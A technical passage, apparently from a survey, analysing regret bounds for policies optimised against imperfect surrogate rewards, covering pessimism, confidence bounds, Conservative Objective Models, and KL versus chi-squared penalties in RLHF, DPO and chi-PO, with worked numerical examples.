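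They also suggest choosing the policy that loses least, over all possible values of r, compared with the best policy for each value, but leave this for future work. The analyst would then not have to pick one value of r, though a certificate would still need a lower limit on r.

### Low error and high regret

A short calculation shows how low the surrogate's average error must be to rule out a high regret. Suppose π̂ has the highest surrogate value but falls short of π* by Δ. The surrogate's errors must then have made up the difference, so

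Σ [π̂(a) − π*(a)] [Ĵ(a) − J(a)] ≥ Δ.

By Cauchy-Schwarz, this is possible only if

ε ≥ Δ / √(Σ [π̂(a) − π*(a)]²/μ(a)).

For the mistake of choosing C over B, Δ is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.40/√(1/0.01 + 1/0.29), or about 0.039. A surrogate with an error below this threshold cannot cause the mistake. The surrogate in the example has an error of 0.071 and does cause it.

For any fixed dataset that includes every action, a low enough error prevents a given regret. How low depends on how rare the actions are in the data, so no single threshold works for all datasets. If C made up one in 10,000 records instead of one in 100, the threshold would be 0.004, and at one in a million it would be 0.0004. An analyst who knows only that a surrogate has a root mean squared error of 0.01 cannot conclude anything about the regret of the policy that maximises it.

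When there are many possible actions, each is usually rare, so a surrogate can be badly wrong about one of them and still have a small average error. Suppose the data cover 10,000 designs equally, and the surrogate is exactly right about all but one, which it overestimates by 0.70. Its root mean squared error is only 0.007, but if the overestimate puts that design at the top of the ranking, a search over all 10,000 will select it.

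### When a wrong reward does no harm

Some methods produce good policies even from rewards that are plainly wrong. Li, Misra and Kolobov (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. On many of these datasets, offline reinforcement learning still produced policies that performed well and behaved safely. Methods that learn by trying out actions in the environment are known to be much more sensitive to the choice of reward.

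Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with limited data. A pessimistic method assigns low values to behaviour that the data do not cover, so it favours policies that stay within the data over the long term, whatever the reward. They call this a survival instinct. If the data are also biased so that nearly every way of staying within them is good, the method will find a good policy. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, every reward in a given class leads to a nearly optimal and safe policy, even if the class does not contain the true reward.

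If a walking robot's records end whenever it falls and the reward is zero everywhere, maximising reward alone does not favour walking over falling. A pessimistic method does favour walking, because it assigns the lowest possible value to situations without data, and a fall leads to such situations. The robot therefore learns to keep walking from the records rather than from the reward.

The three actions show the same effect and how it can disappear. If the surrogate is the true values multiplied by −1, A, B and C score −0.50, −0.60 and −0.20. Maximising the score selects C, which loses 0.40 compared with B. A pessimistic method first subtracts the half-widths for 1,000 records, which are 0.058, 0.091 and 0.489. The scores become −0.558, −0.691 and −0.689, so the method selects A and loses 0.10. With 100,000 records in the same proportions, the half-widths are a tenth as large, C scores −0.249,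 and the pessimistic method also selects C.

Li and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the error thresholds above because the thresholds concern a method that only maximises the surrogate, on data that include a bad action with a high surrogate value, whereas the theorem applies to a pessimistic method on data that leave a policy few ways to behave badly while staying within coverage. Laidlaw and colleagues have a similar result. If the base policy is within κ standard deviations of the best possible value, so is any policy with a positive bound, because it is at least as good as the base policy.

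A good result on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the reward was right, and Li and colleagues argue that researchers should account for the survival instinct when they interpret and design benchmarks. A useful control is to train the same method on the same data with a reward of zero. If the resulting policy is about as good, the original reward contributed little. This comparison requires the true objective, which is available in a benchmark but not to an analyst who has only wrongly labelled records. The analyst also cannot use those labels to check whether the behaviour in the data is good enough for the survival instinct to help.

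## Choosing the policy by its lower bound instead of its surrogate score

The pessimistic methods that Li and colleagues tested rest on a short theorem about regret. Suppose that b(π) limits the surrogate's error in both directions for every policy, so that |Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ b(π). One such allowance is √C(π) × ε. A greedy rule picks the policy with the highest surrogate value, and the regret identity then gives

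J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ b(π*) + b(π̂).

A pessimistic rule picks the policy with the highest value of Ĵ(π) − b(π) instead. For that policy,

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − b(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − b(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2b(π*).

The first step applies the error bound at π̂, and the last applies it at π*. The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound. Rearranging shows that the regret is at most 2b(π*).

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this proof in a footnote of *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They believe the result was already folklore but could not find an earlier paper containing it. The proof never uses the optimality of π*, so the inequality holds for every comparator at once. Buckman and colleagues had already stated it in that form, showing that the value of the chosen policy is at least the maximum of J(π) − 2b(π) over all policies.

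The greedy bound contains b(π̂), and nobody knows in advance which policy will have the highest surrogate value. Guaranteeing low regret therefore requires data that cover every policy the search might return. Under pessimism, the data need to cover only one good policy. Jiang and Xie call these two conditions all-policy and single-policy coverage, and organise much of the theory around them.

In the three-action example, b is 0.131 for B and 0.707 for C. Against B, the regret bound is 0.131 + 0.707 = 0.838 for the greedy rule and 0.263 for the pessimistic rule. If C made up one in 10,000 records and ε stayed the same, the greedy bound would exceed 7, but the pessimistic bound would still be 0.263.

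### Why a higher certificate can come with a lower true value

Among single actions, the pessimistic rule picks B, whose certificate is 0.459. The theorem already guaranteed a value of at least 0.600 − 0.263 = 0.337, because B was available as a comparator. The certificate is higher because it uses the chosen policy's surrogate value.

A policy may also choose at random, and the rule then does something less obvious. The table gives the results for several policies.

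| Policy | Surrogate value | Allowance | Certificate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.510 | 0.085 | 0.426 | 0.500 |
| Always B | 0.590 | 0.131 | 0.459 | 0.600 |
| Always C | 0.900 | 0.707 | 0.193 | 0.200 |
| Same proportions as the data | 0.537 | 0.071 | 0.466 | 0.526 |
| Best mixture of A and B (0.44, 0.56) | 0.555 | 0.083 | 0.472 | 0.556 |
| Best mixture of all three (0.31, 0.61, 0.08) | 0.592 | 0.103 | 0.489 | 0.535 |

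The rule selects the last policy because it has the highest certificate, but always choosing B would earn 0.065 more. The selected policy chooses C, the worst action, 8 per cent of the time.

The certificate is the policy's value in the worst world consistent with ε. For a policy that always chooses B, the surrogate is right about A and C in that world, but B is worth only 0.459. The mixture would have a value of 0.512 there because it relies less on B. In the mixture's own worst case, all three actions are worth 0.489, so changing the proportions could not improve it. Mixing protects against surrogate errors when we don't know which actions they affect. In the actual world, the surrogate slightly underestimates B, so this protection is unnecessary and mixing only lowers the policy's value.

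C enters the mixture because its surrogate value is very high and a small share of it adds little to the coverage coefficient. Removing it would lower the certificate from 0.489 to 0.472 but raise the true value from 0.535 to 0.556. A certificate limits how bad a policy can be, but the policy with the highest certificate need not have the highest true value. If the purpose is a guarantee, the mixture with C is the right choice.

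### Lower confidence bounds for each action

In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues analyse the simplest implementation. The algorithm averages the recorded results for each action, subtracts the half-width of a Hoeffding confidence interval, and chooses the action with the highest lower bound. For an action without records, it uses an average of 0 and subtracts 1.

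With 1,000 records, the half-widths for A, B and C were 0.058, 0.091 and 0.489. If the recorded averages are 0.51, 0.59 and 0.90, the lower bounds are 0.452, 0.499 and 0.411, so the algorithm chooses B. This method has a proven guarantee if the recorded results are right on average. Here they are not, because C's recorded average is 0.90 and its true value is 0.20. The algorithm chooses B only because C's half-width is still large. If the three averages stay the same as records accumulate, it switches to C at about 1,650 records.

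For linear surrogates, the half-width of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues replaces Hoeffding's. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* proves that subtracting a half-width of this form gives a regret of at most twice the average half-width under the comparator. In the earlier two-drug example, the half-width for the untried combination was 0.18, so the regret against giving both drugs is at most 0.36. The paper calls the error at the chosen policy "spurious correlation", because the policy and the errors depend on the same records, and calls the error at the comparator "intrinsic uncertainty". Pessimism removes only the spurious correlation. The paper also shows that no method can remove the intrinsic uncertainty, and that its algorithm is optimal for linear problems apart from factors that depend on the numbers of features and steps.

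### The worst surrogate in a confidence set

A more general method does not need a separate width for each action. The analyst

1. collects every function in the class F that fits the records nearly as well as the best one,
2. finds, for each policy, the function in this set that gives it the lowest value, and
3. chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest.

If the set contains the true objective J, the lowest value it allows for each policy is a valid lower bound on that policy's true value, and the regret is at most the range of values the set allows for the comparator. The proof depends on realizability and on a threshold large enough to keep J in the set. In the three-action example, let the set contain all functions whose root mean squared distance from Ĵ under μ is at most ε. The lowest value is then exactly Ĵ(π) − √C(π) × ε, so the method selects the same mixture as before.

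Cheng and colleagues use a relative version. For a single decision, the critic f minimises

[average of f under π − average of f under μ] + β × (error of f on the data),

and the policy maximises the bracket. Suppose that data are unlimited and F contains J. Since J has no error on the data, the minimum cannot exceed J(π) − J(μ). The error term is never negative, so the bracket at the chosen f is a lower bound on the true improvement over the data policy. For the data policy itself, the bracket is zero whatever f is. The policy with the highest bracket is therefore at least as good as the data policy, if the latter is among the candidates. This holds for every β ≥ 0.

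With the same confidence set as above, the relative rule would keep the data policy μ on the three actions, because no departure from μ is guaranteed to improve on it. The data policy's true value is 0.526, below the mixture's 0.535. But an analyst who knows this value from the recorded results can certify 0.526 for the data policy, which is more than the 0.489 certified for the mixture. Ordinary pessimism can thus select a policy with a lower guarantee than the one already in use.

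### Divergence penalties and ensembles

Many methods maximise Ĵ(π) − λD(π, μ), where D measures the policy's divergence from the data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the pessimistic rule whenever λD(π, μ) is a valid allowance for the surrogate's error. For example, if D = √C(π), λ must be at least ε. A KL penalty also requires the errors to satisfy the exponential-moment condition. If the analyst picks λ by trial and error, the method has the same form but is only a heuristic. Chi-squared penalties for language models follow the same logic, as does the related practice of sampling several answers and keeping the best.

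An analyst can estimate the allowance for error by training an ensemble of surrogates from different random starting points and measuring how much they disagree. The analyst then scores each design by the lowest prediction, or by the mean prediction minus a multiple of the spread. No general theorem guarantees that the spread exceeds the error. The surrogates may all have learned the same mistake, as the independently fitted surrogates of Bastani and colleagues did.

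In the 2021 experiments of Trabucco and colleagues, ensembles helped, but much of the benefit may have come from averaging out noise rather than from pessimism. Over seven design tasks, searching a single surrogate gave an average normalised score of 0.750. Searching the minimum of an ensemble gave 0.829, and searching its mean, which involves no pessimism, gave 0.852.

### Conservative Objective Models

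Trabucco and colleagues' own method, Conservative Objective Models, changes how the surrogate learns instead of subtracting an allowance afterwards. It alternates between searching for flattering designs and pushing down their predicted values:

1. Take a recorded design and change it by 50 steps of gradient ascent, each of which raises the current surrogate's prediction.
2. Update the surrogate to reduce half its mean squared error on the records, plus α times the difference between its average prediction for the altered designs and its average prediction for the recorded ones.
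3. Repeat until training ends, then start from the best recorded design and take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the finished surrogate.

Training lowers the surrogate's predictions for the designs its searches reach, and raises them for recorded designs so that those predictions don't become too low as well. The final search takes the same number of steps as the searches in training, so that it stays among designs whose predictions were lowered.

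The effect is easiest to see if the surrogate can take any value at each action. Let ν be the distribution of designs that the search finds. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a conservative surrogate of

Ĵ(a) + α[1 − ν(a)/μ(a)],

where Ĵ is the ordinary fit. The deduction is proportional to a density ratio, so an action loses most if the search often finds it and the data rarely contain it.

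Trabucco and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the average predicted value of the designs the search finds is no higher than their average true value. They assume that the true objective is Lipschitz and that a standard approximation for very wide networks describes the network. The analyst cannot tell from the records whether α is large enough. The bound also applies to an average over designs found from many starting points, so it may not hold for the one the analyst builds.

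In the three-action example, with α = 0.027 and a search that always finds the highest predictions, training settles when all three predictions are about 0.537. The search then finds B 86 per cent of the time and C otherwise. The average true value of the actions it finds is 0.542, so the theorem's conclusion holds, but the prediction for C is more than twice its true value.

Conservative training is therefore a heuristic, and the theorem covers only a simplified version of it. It did very well in 2021, averaging a normalised score of 0.985 over the seven tasks, and was the only method in the comparison to beat the best recorded design on every task. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored by the true value of the best one, so we can infer little from these results about the safety of a single proposal. The invariant models of Qi and colleagues followed in 2022.

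### How fast the regret shrinks

For separate averages, Rashidinejad and colleagues turn the pessimism theorem into a rate. Let C be the coverage coefficient of the best action, which is 1 divided by its share of the data. Out of N records, about N/C are of this action, and the chance of fewer than half that number is small. Its half-width is then at most √(C ln(2K/δ)/N), where K is the number of actions. Doubling it gives

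regret ≤ 2√(C ln(2K/δ)/N),

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, once N is at least 8C ln(1/δ). With B as the best action and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.26 for 1,000 records and 0.026 for 100,000, if the recorded results are unbiased. The same formula holds for any other action as comparator, with its own coverage coefficient in place of C.

The greedy rule has no such guarantee. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that for any dataset size of 500 or more, there is a problem in which the best action has over 90 per cent of the records, yet the greedy rule's expected regret is nearly 0.3. The regret again comes from inferior actions with only one or two records. A larger dataset does not rule this out, because a different problem can have inferior actions that are rarer still.

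When C is at least 2, no method can guarantee a regret below the order of √(C/N), so the pessimistic rate is the best possible apart from the logarithm. When C is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data, and it works better to choose the most common action and ignore the results. For C = 1.5, two actions and 100 records, this rule's regret bound is 0.003, whereas the pessimistic bound with δ = 0.05 is 0.51. But if the best action is in the minority, this rule fails however many records there are.

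With several contexts, such as types of patient, pessimism no longer has this weakness. Let S be the number of contexts, at least two, and define C as the largest ratio, over contexts, of the context's frequency in use to the share of records that show the best action in that context. The pessimistic rule's regret is then of order

√(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N,

apart from logarithms, and no method can guarantee less. The S/N term comes from contexts in which the best action never appears in the records. If the data come almost entirely from an expert, C is close to 1 and the regret shrinks as 1/N, as it does for direct imitation. The analyst does not have to know C to get this rate. Choosing the most common action loses its advantage here because the few non-expert records may all fall in one rare context, where the best action is then no longer in the majority.

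### Is pessimism optimal?

Xiao and colleagues object that an analysis of worst cases does not favour pessimism at all. They fix the number of records for each action and compare rules that maximise Ĵ(π) − k b(π). Pessimism has k = 1 and the greedy rule has k = 0. An optimistic rule has k = −1, so it adds the allowance and favours actions with few records. The algebra used for the pessimism theorem gives, for any k,

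regret ≤ (1 + k) b(π*) + (1 − k) b(π̂).

If no action's allowance exceeds b_max, the rule for any k from −1 to 1 has a regret of at most 2b_max. Xiao and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of all these rules is of order 1/√n_min, apart from a logarithmic factor, where n_min is the smallest number of records for any action. They also prove that no method can guarantee a lower order, so all three rules are minimax optimal in this sense.

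C shows why. When ten of the 1,000 records are of C, the pessimistic rule chooses B and the other two rules choose C. As in the earlier comparison of two worlds, B is better than C if C is worth 0.20 but worse if C is worth 0.90, and a worst case over all possible values includes both values.

Comparing methods problem by problem does not identify a best one either, because every method falls far behind some reasonable competitor on some problem. Xiao and colleagues show this with two problems that have the same two actions but differ in which action is better. A rule biased towards one action does extremely well when that action is better and less well when it is not, yet it can still be minimax optimal. No single rule can match both biased rules where each does well. On at least one of the problems, the ratio of its regret to that of the biased rule grows without limit as data accumulate.

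Rashidinejad and colleagues' results are compatible with this because they take the worst case over a different set of problems, in which coverage of the best action is fixed and the other actions can be arbitrarily rare. If some poor action has a single record, n_min is 1 and the bound of Xiao and colleagues is useless for every rule. Pessimism still has a regret of order √(C/N) on such problems, while the greedy rule can fail badly. The apparent disagreement is about whether the analyst has reason to think that a good action is well recorded. The analyst often has such a reason when the records come from experienced doctors or engineers, but not when they come from a deliberately bad policy.

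Xiao and colleagues offer two arguments for pessimism. One is based on how often the pessimistic rule has a lower regret bound than the optimistic one. Suppose that a random subset of the actions has unlimited records and the rest have one each. With two actions, the pessimistic rule has the lower bound at least half the time. With ten actions, of which five have unlimited records, it does so at least 99.6 per cent of the time. The pessimistic rule needs the data to cover only one good action, whereas the optimistic rule needs them to cover every bad action it might otherwise choose. In simulations that measured actual regret, the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule did best approached 100 per cent as the number of actions grew. The optimistic rule did best when the data policy had neglected the good actions and tried the rest evenly.

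In their other argument, Xiao and colleagues measure regret relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value. By this measure, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. This criterion makes precise what pessimism is good at, but it will not persuade an analyst who cares about absolute regret. They present it only as a characterisation of pessimism.

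A different objection to choosing by the lower bound comes from Bayesian analysis. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that the greedy rule has the lowest expected regret of any rule if the analyst's prior over possible true objectives is correct. In each context, the greedy rule takes the action with the highest expected value given the records, so no other rule can do better on average over contexts and datasets.

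The greedy rule here chooses the action with the highest posterior mean, which already makes some allowance for scarce data. Suppose the prior for each action is worth ten results that average 0.50. If C has two results that average 0.90, its posterior mean is (2 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.50)/12 ≈ 0.57. B has 290 results that average 0.59, so its posterior mean is almost 0.59 and the greedy rule chooses B. If C had ten results with the same average, its posterior mean would be 0.70 and the rule would choose C.

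If the prior is right, the policy with the highest posterior expected value is the best on average, and choosing by the lower bound instead sacrifices some average performance. But the records contain little to correct a prior that is wrong about rarely recorded actions, and the choice of rule matters most for those actions. The Bayesian result also concerns an average over many possible worlds, so it does not guarantee the policy's performance in the actual one.

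Lee and colleagues convert their bounds on reward error into regret bounds by choosing the policy either greedily or pessimistically. These two rules differ when coverage is poor, but the choice between them hardly matters when the data cover every policy well, because b(π) is then small everywhere.

### A penalty that is too low or too high

The formula with k also shows the effect of misjudging the allowance. If k is below 1, the regret bound again includes b(π̂), the error at a policy that the data may not cover. If k is above 1, that term is zero or negative and can be dropped, but the comparator's allowance is multiplied by 1 + k. The table applies different values of k to the three actions.

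| k | Best single action | True value | Best mixture of A, B and C | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 0.20 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | C | 0.20 | 0, 0.66, 0.34 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | B | 0.60 | 0, 0.85, 0.15 | 0.541 |
| 1 | B | 0.60 | 0.31, 0.61, 0.08 | 0.535 |
| 2 | A | 0.50 | 0.56, 0.41, 0.04 | 0.529 |
| Very large | A | 0.50 | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 0.526 |

Among single actions, the rule chooses C for any k below 0.54, B up to 1.71, and A beyond that. Too low a penalty makes the result 0.40 worse, and too high a penalty makes it 0.10 worse. As k grows, the mixture approaches the data policy, and the single-action rule chooses the most common action in the records. Excessive pessimism is therefore only as bad as the recorded behaviour, which may still be very bad. A penalty slightly below 1 gives the best mixture here, but its certificate is not guaranteed to be valid.

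Ordinary validation helps little in setting k, because the held-out error under μ is the same whichever policy the analyst chooses. Theory gives no universal value either. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, with a single context, no setting of their penalty gives the best rate both when the best action has most of the records and when it does not. The very fast rate in the first case requires a penalty that grows as a power of N, which is much too large in the second.

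Trabucco and colleagues avoid choosing α separately for each task. They set a limit, τ, on how far the average prediction for altered designs may exceed the average for recorded ones, and adjust α during training to stay within it. After normalising the objectives, they used τ = 0.5 for all tasks with continuous designs and τ = 2 for all tasks with discrete ones. Their results on two tasks were not very sensitive to τ. But limiting the surrogate's predictions provides no evidence about the true values.

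A badly chosen β does less harm under the relative rule of Cheng and colleagues, because the rule's guarantee relative to the data policy holds for every β. A low β means more pessimism, since the critic is then fitted less closely to the records. In one of their simulated control tasks, the method beat the data policy for β from 0.01 to 10, while a comparable method without the relative comparison did so only in a narrow range. They suggest starting at β = 0 and raising it gradually while testing each policy in use, since none should do worse than the data policy if the assumptions hold. An analyst who has only the records can't run these live tests and must settle for a β that is safe but possibly far from the best.

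## Policies optimised against reward models for language models

In language model training, an action is a whole answer to a prompt. People seldom score answers numerically, but they can compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit the reward model to these choices. μ is usually the output of the base model, by which we mean the language model before this stage of training.

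### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Most of the theory assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(J(a) − J(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If J(a) exceeds J(b) by 1, the person prefers a 73 per cent of the time. The analyst picks the function f from a class F that makes the recorded choices most likely, by maximising the sum of ln σ(f(preferred) − f(rejected)) over all recorded pairs.

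As with the pairwise loss, adding 10 to f for every answer to one prompt changes none of these differences, so comparisons identify only differences in value between answers to the same prompt. The mean squared error ε² is the wrong measure for such a surrogate, because a harmless shift can make it arbitrarily large. The pairwise error is a suitable replacement. Let e(a) = f(a) − J(a), and let ε_pair² be the average of [e(a) − e(b)]² over a and b drawn independently from μ. This equals twice the variance of e under μ. For the three actions, ε_pair² is 0.0098, so ε_pair is about 0.099.

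To carry this error over to a new policy, we compare the policy with the base model. The error in the predicted gain of π over μ is

Σ π(a) e(a) − Σ μ(a) e(a) = Σ μ(a) [π(a)/μ(a) − 1] [e(a) − ē],

where ē is the average error under μ. By Cauchy-Schwarz this is at most √D(π) × ε_pair, where D(π) = [C(π) − 1]/2 is half the chi-squared divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a close relative of this inequality for absolute errors and build their method on it.

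For a policy that always chooses B, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.053 over the data, and the allowance is 0.109. For C, the predicted gain is 0.363 and the allowance is 0.695. Each allowance is larger than the predicted gain, so comparisons with this much error are not accurate enough to guarantee that either policy is an improvement.

The pairwise error shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but it shrinks more slowly when the true values span a wider range. An answer that is better by 5 wins 99.3 per cent of comparisons and one that is better by 6 wins 99.8 per cent, so distinguishing the two cases takes a great many comparisons. The known bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range. Huang and colleagues regard this factor as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

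### The baseline in the coverage term

Any policy can serve as the baseline, not only the base model used above. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) collect every reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum, then choose the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference distribution. This is a relative version of the confidence-set method, needed because comparisons identify only differences in reward.

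The coverage term must then include the baseline. For a comparator π and a baseline ν, it is the largest value, over all f in the class, of

(average error in f's predicted advantage of π over ν) / (root mean squared error of f's predicted differences on the recorded pairs).

This ratio can be infinite if ν gives answers that never occur in the records, even when the records cover the comparator perfectly. The recorded pairs also have to connect the two policies. If people compared A only with B, and C only with a fourth answer, then all four answers are in the records, but an unrestricted class can fit any difference between A and C. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution of one of the two answers in each recorded pair as the reference, which avoids the worst of these problems.

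Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a bound with all its constants. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.) Let K be the coverage term, R the range of the true values, N the number of comparisons and |F| the size of the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of their theoretical algorithm is at most

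[√6 (1 + e^R)² (K² + 1) √ln(|F|/δ) + 4 KL(π‖μ)] / (4√N).

With R = 1, a million reward functions, δ = 0.05, independent pairs from μ and the base model as baseline, K² is at most D(π), which is 1.22 for B. The bound on the regret against B is 0.25 with 100,000 comparisons and 0.08 with a million. For C, D(π) is 49.5 and the bound with 100,000 comparisons is above 5, so it is vacuous.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

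The usual safeguard in RLHF is to maximise f(π) − β KL(π‖μ), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Consider first what happens with D(π) in place of KL. The chosen policy π̂ has at least as high a penalised score as the comparator π*, so the regret identity and the allowance √D × ε_pair give

regret ≤ ε_pair √D(π*) + β D(π*) + [ε_pair √D(π̂) − β D(π̂)].

The bracket depends on π̂, but it cannot exceed ε_pair²/(4β), however large D(π̂) is, because D grows faster than its square root. Choosing β = ε_pair/(2√D(π*)) makes the whole bound 2 ε_pair √D(π*), which has the same factor of two as the pessimism theorem. For B, the bound is 0.22.

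This argument fails when KL is in the bracket. KL is at most ln C(π), so √D(π̂) can grow without limit while the penalty barely increases. A policy that always chooses C has a KL divergence of 4.6 but a D of 49.5.

The two penalties also produce policies of different shapes. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e^(f(a)/β) and rescales, so an overrated answer gains exponentially. Under the chi-squared penalty the probability is

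π(a) = μ(a) × max{0, [f(a) − λ]/β},

with λ set so that the probabilities add up to 1, and an overrated answer gains only in proportion to its score. The table applies both to the three actions.

| β | True value, KL | Share of C, KL | True value, chi-squared | Share of C, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.526 | 0.01 | 0.526 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.518 | 0.06 | 0.528 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.27 | 0.530 | 0.05 |
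| 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.92 | 0.535 | 0.08 |
| 0.03 | 0.200 | 1.00 | 0.541 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.200 | 1.00 | 0.467 | 0.33 |

The same β can give the two penalties different strengths, so the fair comparison is between the best result for each. With the KL penalty, no β improves on the data policy's value of 0.526 by more than 0.0003. A KL penalty weak enough to let much probability shift from A to B lets far more shift to C. The chi-squared penalty reaches 0.541 at β = 0.03 and peaks at 0.542 at a slightly smaller β. Both penalties fall well short of the 0.60 that B would earn, and the chi-squared penalty also fails once β is small enough.

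Limiting KL divergence protects much less well against overestimates when the surrogate's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that answers with a total probability of q under the base model have surrogate errors of at least M. A policy that gives one of these answers with probability p, and otherwise copies the base model, has a KL divergence of at most p ln(1/q), but its surrogate value is too high by about pM. If M grows faster than ln(1/q) as the answers get rarer, choosing rare enough answers and a suitable p makes the divergence arbitrarily small and the overestimate arbitrarily large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Such a policy can have a very high reward and be no more useful than the base model. They also showed that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value.

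In the earlier example, where the surrogate was wrong by a million on extremely rare actions, the policy's KL divergence is about 0.03 but its D is about 5 × 10¹¹. A chi-squared penalty would rule that policy out as long as the errors have finite variance. Kwa and colleagues searched for heavy tails in open reward models and found scores consistent with light ones. That is reassuring about the catastrophic case, but in the three-action example the KL penalty gains nothing even though the errors are bounded.

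### The χPO algorithm and its guarantee

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the best policy for a reward f satisfies f(a) = β ln[π(a)/μ(a)] plus a constant for each prompt, and that constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) therefore substitutes β ln(π/μ) for f in the Bradley-Terry likelihood and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. χPO, from Huang and colleagues, replaces ln z with z + ln z, where z is the ratio π/μ, and clips the resulting differences to a fixed range.

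The extra z comes from adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Only the chi-squared penalty provides pessimism, but on its own it can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the policy then no longer determines the reward. The KL penalty prevents this. Any positive weight on KL up to 1 gives the same guarantee.

The proof treats the trained policy as a reward model in disguise. Huang and colleagues show that the policy χPO returns is the best one for its own implied reward minus both penalties, so the argument with the bracket applies. Let C* be the comparator's coverage coefficient, n the number of comparisons, |Π| the number of candidate policies, L = ln(|Π|/δ), and V an upper limit on differences in implied reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the regret against every comparator at once is at most

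V e^(2R) √(C* L/n) + β C* + V² e^(4R) L/(β n).

Choosing the best β for a given comparator reduces this to the order of the first term. The bound depends only on how well the data cover the comparator, whereas DPO's guarantees depend on how well the data cover every policy it might return. The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the best policy under the mixed penalty. It is useful for showing how regret shrinks with more data, but of little use as a numerical guarantee, because the factor e^(2R) is about 7 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5.

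Choosing β to get the guarantee with √C* requires knowing C*, which the analyst does not. With β proportional to 1/√n, the guarantee still holds for all comparators, but with C* in place of √C*. When a class of bounded reward functions generates the policies, a single β achieves the √C* rate for every comparator, but Huang and colleagues say that it is unclear how to find this β from data.

χPO was tested on summarising online posts, using a language model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the judge preferred to a baseline's, averaged over three training runs.

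| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual DPO setting, in the top row, the difference is within the noise. χPO's benefit is robustness to a badly chosen β or overlong training, which matters when nobody can measure the true objective to tune them. The experiment is small and described in the paper as preliminary, and χPO also got worse with four passes at the higher β.

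All of this assumes that each answer has a value and that people prefer answers with higher values. Real preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The natural goal is then a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering such a policy are no longer enough for a guarantee. They measure a policy's shortfall by how far rival policies can beat it, and construct two problems in which the data cover such an unbeaten policy well and only two preference models are possible. Every method still has an expected shortfall of at least 1/8 on one of the problems, however many comparisons it has. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee if, for every policy, the data cover some policy that does almost as well as possible against it.

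### Whether a supervised loss is enough

Liu and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, adding an ordinary imitation loss to DPO. They start from a pessimistic problem in which the policy is chosen to do best against an adversary, who picks a reward function that keeps the policy's advantage over a baseline small while still fitting the comparisons. If the order of maximising and minimising can be swapped, the problem reduces to minimising the DPO loss plus a multiple of −ln π(a), averaged over answers a from the baseline. If the baseline is the preferred answers in the dataset, the extra term is the supervised fine-tuning loss that developers already use.

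A small example shows why adding an imitation term to DPO's loss might work. There are three possible answers, a, b and c, and the data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. DPO's loss is lowest when π(b) = 0, however the remaining probability is split between a and c, even though c may be terrible. The imitation term breaks the tie in favour of a. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with two 7-billion-parameter chat models, the combined loss did better than DPO on standard chat benchmarks.

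The swap is the weak point because it requires a convexity-like property of the class of reward functions, which linear classes have but neural networks in general do not. Huang and colleagues give a counterexample. The base model gives answer a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. The analyst knows that a₀ has reward 1/2, that a₃ has reward 0, and that one of a₁ and a₂ has reward 1 and the other 0, but not which. With n = 100 comparisons, there is a 13 per cent chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ ever appears. The two possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the imitation loss does not separate them either, because the base model gives a₁ and a₂ equally often, so the method may choose the wrong one.

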